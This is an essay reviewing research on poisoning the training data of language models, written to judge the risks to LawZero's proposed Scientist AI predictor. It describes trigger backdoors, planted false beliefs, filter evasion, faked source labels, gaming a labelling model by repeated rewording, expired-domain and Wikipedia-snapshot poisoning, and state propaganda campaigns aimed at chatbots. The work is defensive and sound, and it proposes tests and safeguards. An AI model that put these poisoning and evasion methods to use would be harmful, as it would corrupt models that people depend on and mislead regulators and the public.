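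Planted evidence can ruin calibration even if the attacker never changes the training data. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a system that looks up documents before answering. With clean documents, 91.4% of the answers the model rated 5 out of 5 for confidence were correct. With poisoned documents, the figure was 61.6%, and the ratings no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026), models that were well calibrated on clean pages averaged 76% confidence on pages with planted evidence but were right only 36.6% of the time.

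### Why bounds stated in fractions miss these attacks

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amount to a contamination rate of about 1.6 in a million. At that rate, the malicious-noise limit still allows a learner to be right almost every time. The backdoor is consistent with this limit because the trigger can be rare. If one prompt in a million contains it, and the model fails on all of those prompts and no others, its error rate is one in a million.

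As with the studies of a new compound, the success of a targeted attack depends on the share of relevant records that are poisoned. When the attack uses a trigger, the relevant records are the ones that contain it, and nearly all of those are poisoned however much clean text the model is trained on.

More training text should help dilute the poison when honest writers also cover the subject. If 1,000 honest documents discuss a compound, 250 planted ones make up 20% of the total. In a dataset 20 times as large, with 20,000 honest documents on the compound, the same 250 would make up 1.2%. A new compound with three published studies is much closer to the case of the trigger, because there is little honest text to dilute the planted documents.

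Average quality does depend on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on increasing shares of corrupted text and measured their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed *C*ε<sup>*a*</sup>, where ε is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the data. In simple smooth models *a* is 2, so reducing the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they varied with model size and training time. But for any positive exponent, the damage approaches zero as the poisoned share does. A developer who monitors only average quality could see it recover as the dataset grows while a backdoor keeps working.

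### What should carry over to a predictor

**The effect of false claims is the most likely to carry over to Scientist AI.** False claims can shift the posterior itself, and a network that imitates the posterior will shift too. But the shifts of 11 to 19 points that Graf and colleagues found in their largest model may overstate the effect, because ordinary language models, unlike Scientist AI, don't contextualize their data.

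Backdoors that produce gibberish or run commands are less relevant, because a system that only returns probabilities cannot run anything. Under an exact posterior, a trigger followed by gibberish would also be just a fact about certain documents, and would not affect the probability that a compound is harmful. But a real network only approximates the posterior, and training does little to correct its errors on inputs that almost never occur. An attacker could try to plant errors on such inputs, tied to a phrase that the maker later includes in its application. LawZero's theorem does cover these departures from *P<sub>n</sub>*, but the argument that they are rare relies on the assumption that nobody arranged them.

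Whether subliminal learning applies to LawZero's systems depends on how they are built. A predictor trained from scratch would not share its starting weights with an attacker's model, so any transfer should usually be weak. The small guardrail that LawZero plans to fine-tune from an existing open model is more exposed, because an attacker can download the same model and use it as the teacher. The attacker would still have to get the teacher's data into the fine-tuning set.

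Attacks on confidence directly target a predictor's output. Zeng and colleagues' method needs access to the training process, which LawZero can guard. But forged or selectively chosen studies in the training data can lower a predictor's estimate of harm without that access.

### Filtering and detection

The filters in Graf and colleagues' simulation let through only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments, but they also let through only 7.2% of pages with genuine ones. Of the pages with planted comments, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and similar features, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter. None of these filters checks for deliberate manipulation.

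Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost all the poison, because a small amount is enough to affect a model. They expect poison written as ordinary prose to be hard for filters to detect. Zhang and colleagues also expect planted beliefs to pass most filters, though a perplexity filter may catch gibberish.

Graf and colleagues suggest using information about where text came from. Developers could handle comments separately from the main text of a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and compare snapshots of a page to find recent additions. These measures would hinder a campaign of fake comments but not a forged study in a journal.

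Standard tests don't reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks when poisoned and 58.3% when not. Zhang and colleagues' models, which were poisoned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, were indistinguishable from clean ones when the trigger was absent.

Attempts to remove a backdoor after training have had mixed results. Pretraining on clean data slowly weakened Souly and colleagues' German backdoor. Zeng and colleagues tried three defences against their confidence attack on one model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions left the attack's success rate at 100%, deleting suspicious words from the input left it at 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's weights reduced it to 76.8%.

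Another approach is to check the model's output. Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run, which works whatever the trigger is. A wrong probability is harder to spot than a malicious command. For medical text, Alber and colleagues compare a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This can expose a falsehood about a familiar drug, but it can't show whether a new compound is toxic, because the graph contains only established facts.

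Developers can at least measure how vulnerable their own training process is. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several known rates and test which ones survive to the end of training. LawZero could run a similar test on the models of under 10 billion parameters that it plans to train from scratch. It would plant false reports about invented compounds in the training data and record how far the predicted probabilities move. This would measure how much forgery it takes to change an answer, but it would not detect whether someone else had already poisoned the data.

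## Experiments on labelling the source of training text

Ordinary language models learn from text that doesn't consistently identify who is making each claim, so experiments that poison them can't show how much contextualization would help. LawZero has not published a test of contextualization. The closest evidence comes from language models trained on text labelled with its source or reliability.

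### Learning which sources to trust

A label helps only if it changes what a model does with the text that follows. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using labels that had no prior meaning. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random aliases. Some documents defined an alias, for example by stating that "xyz" is Cleopatra. Others contained questions and answers about xyz. Each definition carried one of two tags, both random strings of characters. The "reliable" tag marked definitions that always agreed with the answers elsewhere in the data, and the "unreliable" tag marked definitions that never did.

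The researchers then trained the model on new definitions with both tags, without any questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model made more use of the definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned the wording of both kinds almost equally well, so the tag mainly affected how the model used them. LawZero wants contextualization to do much the same. The difference in use was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters.

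Some of the other results would help an attacker. When most definitions with the good tag were true, the model relied more on the occasional false ones than on true definitions with the bad tag. This favours a source that builds a reputation for accuracy in order to lie once.

A more direct test asked the model for the name behind an alias. The model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they trained on all the data together. If the effect is real, a discredited source could gain influence by changing its name. The tags had a clear effect only when the person's name came at the end of the definition, so LawZero would need to test the exact format of its records.

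### Source labels in pretraining

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that labels ordinary web text by putting each page's web address before it and leaving the addresses out during the last part of training. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. Including a suitable address in the prompt also reduced harmful output, which suggests that the models had learned what kind of text to expect from different sites. But a model can learn a site's style without learning how accurate its content is.

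*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also harm performance. It used artificial grammars, which are sets of rules that generate text with a known hidden structure. Models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring this structure from short prompts, and about as good at inferring it from longer ones. A model that relies on labels may therefore be worse at judging a short text by its content, which would matter if an attacker had falsified the label.

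Labels can also help trace an answer to its source. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes a method that gives every pretraining document an identifier and then teaches the model to name the document behind each answer. The second stage uses only some of the documents, so that the test can check whether the skill carries over to the rest. A regulator could use such identifiers to find the planted study behind a suspiciously low estimate of harm. They would be less useful if the estimate rested on hundreds of planted reports, because removing one would change little.

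### How deeply a planted fact takes hold

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied what happens after a model has learned a falsehood. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on invented news articles, textbooks and papers that treated a false claim as true. For each of 24 claims, they used 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They say a model believes a claim to the extent that it uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does true statements.

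One of the claims was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test its effect, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. In tasks like these, the models' answers often relied on the planted claims even though the questions didn't mention them. A planted belief about the compound could similarly affect a predictor's answers about factory accidents or hospital admissions, which a guardrail might use to estimate harm.

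The beliefs were also hard to remove. Telling the models that their training had included something false and asking them to reason from first principles weakened the beliefs only slightly. Most of the beliefs also persisted through a four-turn debate with another AI model. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason at length, extra reasoning made almost no difference. Larger models held the planted beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones, so greater capability alone may not protect a predictor.

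Belief was weakest for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A model trained on this claim used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. A claim that a new compound is harmless does not contradict basic knowledge.

Models usually adopted the more plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Generating all 40,000 documents for one claim cost about $80. But planted text made up half of the documents in the main fine-tuning runs, a far larger share than an attacker could expect in a pretraining set, so the study is better evidence of how planted beliefs behave than of how easily an outsider could plant them.

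Inspecting a model's internal activity may not reveal the falsehoods either. Slocum and colleagues planted 20 true and 20 false facts in a model with 8 billion parameters and trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones. The classifier caught most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the planted one. The researchers think this happened because the planted documents used words expressing surprise unusually often. An attacker could avoid such words.

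### Documents that announce they are false

Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make AI models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the most implausible claims but had little or no effect on the others. The models could easily recognize the documents as false when asked directly, but training on them still changed the models' answers.

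The apparent credibility of the source made little difference. Training instilled belief in the claims about equally well whether the documents named well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests, though this also made the documents more generic.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, but a difference in the training data may explain the conflict. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with aliases, other documents showed which tag went with true definitions, so a model could use the tags to make better predictions. Slocum and colleagues trained each model on documents with the same kind of notice or source, and nothing in that data rewarded the model for discounting some of the documents. If this explanation is right, a source label helps only when the training data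 also contains evidence about the source's reliability. Scientist AI's factual observations could provide that evidence in chemistry, but they would be much rarer in politics.

One kind of label did prevent the false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues trained models on conversations that began with an instruction that listed the false claims, identified them as false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction, the models no longer acted as if the claims were true. They suggest that training had changed how the models play a role without changing their ordinary answers. This is encouraging for contextualization, which also gives a model a reason, other than truth, for a claim to appear in the data.

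Scientist AI may also be less vulnerable than ordinary language models to the problem with the notices. An ordinary model learns to reproduce the words of a document even if a notice labels them false, whereas LawZero's predictor would assign a separate probability to whether a claim is true.

However, Bengio and colleagues want the same words to express both a fact and the content of a claim about it, so that the network can learn a single representation for both. In an imperfect network, this sharing might let repetition of a claim distort the predicted probability that it is true. For example, thousands of records that the maker called the compound harmless could lower the predicted probability of harm too much. Nobody will know how large this effect is until someone trains such a predictor and measures it.

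### What LawZero has tested and what it proposes

LawZero's *Research* page lists one experiment, which found that language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. The experiment does not involve contextualized data or a trained predictor. The safety paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero said the computing resources donated by NVIDIA were essential for training and evaluating parts of the system at scale, so most of this work had probably not been done yet.

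Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of whether a predictor has learned the difference between a fact and a report of it:

- Compare its answers to "the compound is harmless" and "the maker said the compound is harmless". If the company's statement is on record, the second should get a probability near 1, while the first should depend on all the evidence.
- Reword or translate a question and check that the probability stays the same.
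- Check that its answers fit together logically. For example, "the compound harms someone" can't be less probable than "the compound harms children".
- Ask factual questions in fields where the training data consists mostly of claims.
- Inspect the Explainer's output to see whether it explains what people said by facts about the world.

Another proposed experiment would fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data and test whether its safety and accuracy improve. This would take less compute than training a predictor from scratch, but a disappointing result would be hard to interpret because the model might have retained behaviour from its original training.

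These tests would show whether the predictor understands its labels, but none of them includes an adversary. Researchers could test contextualization more directly by training one copy of a model on planted reports as raw text and another on the same reports as contextualized records, then comparing how far their estimates of harm move. They could also adapt *The SMeL Test* (2025), which gives language models documents labelled with web addresses. It checks whether the models ignore untrustworthy sources and whether they follow the better source when two disagree.

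### Attacks on the labels

Once a model gives weight to a source's name, attackers have a reason to fake it. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 language models on conflicting claims from invented sources. The models preferred claims attributed to governments and newspapers over claims from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. The claims were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would treat them in training data.

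The same problem affects models that process images. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that such models have learned to treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and warns that an attacker could exploit this to make dubious content look trustworthy. The attacker would only need to present a planted report as the work of a respected outlet.

Contextualization software could make similar mistakes when it records who said what. If it credits one author's ten favourable reports to ten independent people, the predictor could become almost certain that a harmful compound is safe. The software needs to verify where a document came from, because anyone can type a laboratory's name at the top of a press release.

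It would be worse if the software recorded the maker's claim as a measurement, because the posterior treats measurements as certain. Some evidence suggests that training can teach a model to accept whatever appears in a particular field. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on documents, each preceded by a marked block containing a false fact. These models accepted facts in such a block more readily than the original model did. But when challenged, they were more likely to abandon those facts than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Scientist AI's predictor would have even less reason to doubt such a field.

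An attacker might get a claim into that field by trial and error. Suppose the software mistakes one planted claim in 10,000 for a measurement, and its mistakes depend on the wording. If 30,000 differently worded claims reached it, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 95%. To get that many claims to the software at the inclusion rate estimated for comment sections (0.13% of pages), the attacker would have to post on about 23 million pages. With a private copy of the software, the attacker could try different wordings until one worked. Posting that wording on about 770 pages would, on average, get it into the training data once. LawZero plans to release its contextualization software before the rest of the system, which would give attackers such a copy unless LawZero used a different version for training.

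This attack fails if engineers use the source of a text to decide whether to label it as fact, as Bengio has described. The attacker would then have to get into a trusted database instead. The rule also makes the labelling software's errors less dangerous. If the software records a real measurement as a claim, the predictor loses some evidence but can still assign the result a high probability.

If a language model does the labelling, an attacker could also poison that model's training data. A trigger phrase in a company's filings might then make the model label them as laboratory results, while it handled every other document correctly. Spot checks on random records would probably miss this, since few of them would contain the phrase. Relabelling a sample of each company's records with different software would be more likely to catch it, as long as the two programs didn't learn from the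 same poisoned data. LawZero should also keep the original text of every record, so that it can correct the labels and retrain the predictor if it discovers an attack later.

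## Attempts to shape AI training data in the real world

To influence a model through its training data, a campaign has to publish text, get it into a training set and change the trained model's answers. Outside the laboratory, most investigators can document only one of these steps. The best-known case is the pro-Russian Pravda network. There is strong evidence that it published the text, but much weaker evidence that training on the text changed models' answers.

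### Publishing for machines

The network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, counted about 6,000 a day that year but found later peaks of 23,000, according to Pulse Z. Few people read the sites, and The Decoder reported that one of them had under 1,000 daily visitors.

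The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded that the network was writing for chatbots and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. That is a reasonable guess, but the network's low readership would also fit a contractor paid by the article.

In June 2026, Bloomberg described 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under US, British and EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), the documents set out explicit plans to influence search engines and chatbots through news outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites resembling Wikipedia. The German project alone called for about 200,000 web pages. At least three of the reference sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents are much better evidence of intent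 than article counts, but a contractor's plans don't show that anything worked.

### What reaches the training data

Many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, an Atlantic Council unit that investigates influence operations, reports that the archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The Pravda network gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to copy. Forty thousand is 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their experiments. But each release of the archive contains about 2 billion items, and developers filter them before training.

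Nobody has shown that a major model was trained on Pravda's articles. DFRLab looked for memorised text by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether the model continued it word for word. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether models train on Pravda. The model did continue, word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

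The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian campaign, although the archive held almost 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, but the failure doesn't prove this, because a model can learn from a text without being able to reproduce it.

Luck also affects what ends up in training data. The websites of Glassbridge, a network that spreads Chinese state media, load their articles with JavaScript. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so it archived empty pages.

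Some developers have begun to filter propaganda out of their training data. The developers of TildeOpen excluded domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, and also filtered Russian-language text by topic. But a list of domains misses copies of the same text on unlisted sites. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched the Chinese part of an open training dataset for text that matched news scripted or curated by the Chinese state. It found 3.1 million matching documents, 1.64% of the total, and only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains.

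The balance of sources can also shift without anyone planting text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., 2026) examined state-owned and state-funded media in FineWeb, a large training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Among the English pages from such media, the share from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. This was mostly because independent public broadcasters fell from about 0.22% to 0.01% of the dataset, while controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%. State media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all pages.

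Li and colleagues attribute the recent part of this change to publishers stopping crawlers from copying their sites. They applied 2025 labels to every year, but using the 2022 labels gives a similar rise, from 33% to 82%. The effect on a predictor resembles that of the compound maker withholding 8 of its 20 studies, except that here the honest sources did the withholding.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

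In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that it had asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories from the Pravda network. The chatbots repeated the network's claims in about a third of their answers, according to the report.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) argues that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure ones, and did not separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. The researchers put 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, four times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim and 34 cited a Pravda site.

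They attribute most of those citations to data voids, topics that reliable sources hardly cover. Five of their prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched very specific Pravda stories, and three concerned well-known claims that the press had debunked. The NewsGuard prompts produced 14 citations in 160 answers, the prompts matching Pravda stories produced 20 in 160, and the prompts about well-known claims produced none in 96. They argue that if Pravda had influenced the models broadly, the models should have cited its sites for all kinds of prompts.

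This is a good argument against a general takeover of chatbots, but it doesn't make the voids harmless. Someone who invents an event creates a void, because honest outlets don't report on events that never happened. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. The motive matters little for the regulator, because a new compound with three published studies is already close to a void.

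Newer audits cover later models. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tests models on false claims in the news generally. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) describes a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, deliberately asked questions that fall in data voids.

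| Audit | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda stories, 10 chatbots | about 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, 4 chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims, 11 chatbots | more than 28% repeated the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models, 3,000 answers | about 17% supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them |
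| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models, 128 answers each | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated the claim |

These figures don't form a trend, because the audits used different questions and counted different things. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer named the source and added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers where it repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48%, which comes to about 20% and 34% of all their answers.

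One of GDI's questions was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Over eight attempts, Mistral's answers ranged from a denial to a plain yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that every report it could find came from Russian state media. Contextualization is meant to preserve roughly this distinction between a fact and a claim.

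### Training or live search

Most current chatbots can search the web, so a false answer may come from a page the system has just read rather than from anything in the model's weights. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that after August 2024 developers gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Both changes made the chatbots more useful but also led them to spread more false claims.

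Timing can sometimes show whether a chatbot got a false claim from training data or live search. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. Despite the post's title, this points to live search, since developers don't collect new data and train a new model in a day. The Volnoye claim dates from July 2026 and Mistral repeated it in August, so it probably came from search too.

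Citations are a less reliable guide. GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without producing citations, so the links under an answer did not include everything it had read. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 but then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers with those sites in the search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim stayed about the same (10 and 13), but the sample was too small to show a difference. Other websites, the wording of the questions or the model's training could explain that.

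Investigators could separate the two routes with records that developers seldom release:

- a log of every page the system fetched for an answer, whether or not it cited the page
- answers from the same version of the model with search turned off
- a dated copy of the training data in which to look for the claim and its copies
- answers about similar false claims that nobody had ever published, as a baseline

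Models sometimes agree with falsehoods they have never encountered, so measuring a campaign's effect requires a baseline. If, with search off, a model accepts 12% of the campaign's claims and 10% of comparable claims invented for the test, the planted text accounts for about 2 percentage points. The most convincing evidence would come from comparing the model with a second one trained the same way but without the campaign's documents.

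Waight and colleagues came closest to this with Chinese state media. They further trained a 13-billion-parameter model on news scripted by the state. After 6,400 documents, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Unscripted news on similar subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects.

Commercial models behave as one would expect if they had learned from such text. They completed distinctive phrases from state media 3–10% of the time, at least as often as common phrases from the Chinese web. On the study's companion website, Waight and colleagues report that nine people who did not know the original language of the answers rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models also answered more favourably about a government in the local language where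 the press was less free. According to Good Authority, Waight and colleagues have since found the same pattern for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 38 countries.

Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have other explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results together. Their study is the strongest field evidence for the training route, though they believe the influence has so far been unintentional. China's government wrote the text to persuade people, and it ended up in the models' training data.

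A pure predictor trained on a fixed dataset doesn't search for documents, so the chatbot audits are a poor guide to how much planted text would change its answers. They would become relevant if the regulator's software looked up new documents for each question. In Li and colleagues' experiment on territorial disputes, giving models a country's state media shifted their answers toward that country's claims. English-language articles aimed at foreigners had the largest effect.

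### Tampering with datasets and crawlers

An attacker may also be able to change a dataset after its builders have checked it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) demonstrated this with large image datasets such as LAION-400M, which were lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloaded the pictures separately. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and put different pictures at those addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

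"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" describes an attack on datasets built from snapshots of Wikipedia. An attacker who knows when the snapshot will reach an article can edit the article just beforehand. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot will still contain it.

The researchers warned the maintainers, and several added checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents that reveal any later change. Checksums also reject harmless changes, such as a resized picture. Wikipedia snapshots need a different remedy, such as copying articles in random order or waiting until editors have had time to review recent changes. Text datasets like FineWeb avoid the problem of expired links by distributing the text itself. None of these measures helps if a page is already false when the builders first copy it, as Pravda's pages are.

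Some people now try to poison AI training data as a protest. According to Futurism, the project Poison Fountain launched in January 2026 to feed corrupted data to AI companies' crawlers. Its members reportedly include employees of major US AI companies. Futurism presented the damage as a theoretical possibility, and no one has since measured an effect on a model. Halder and colleagues found that damage to a model's overall quality depends on the poisoned share of its training data, so sabotaging that quality is harder than planting one falsehood.

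### Forged institutions and journalists

Filters and source labels depend on knowing who wrote a text. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns that invented authors. Russian operatives set up a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and did much of the center's published research in good faith. The operatives also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

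The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names between July 2025 and October 2026. The outlets included the Middle East Monitor and the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) had exposed a similar front in August, the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, reported that the institute listed at least three CFR experts, none of whom had heard of it. Much of the academic work on the institute's website appeared to be copied from other authors.

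These campaigns targeted readers, editors and politicians. OpenAI did not show that any of the text entered a training set or changed a model's answers. The campaigns are relevant because they produced the kind of records that contextualization would have to label. A label such as "this outlet published an article under this name" would be accurate for all the Iranian articles. But software that recorded seven journalists as seven separate sources would make one operation look like independent agreement, which can change a posterior substantially.

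An episode in Peru was even harder to trace. According to NPR, the Russian operatives said they had posed as a regional education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. At least one event took place. A Polish outlet reported it, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The event, the article and the proposal were all real, so someone checking each record would have found nothing forged. The only false part was the letter or call that started it, which would probably never appear in a training set.

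NPR also reports that the operatives took credit for events they had not caused, so their internal reports are weak evidence of what they achieved.

The compound's maker could copy the research center by funding an institute under another name, hiring honest toxicologists and holding back their unfavourable results. The contextualization software could detect this only with information about who paid for the institute, which the articles would not contain.
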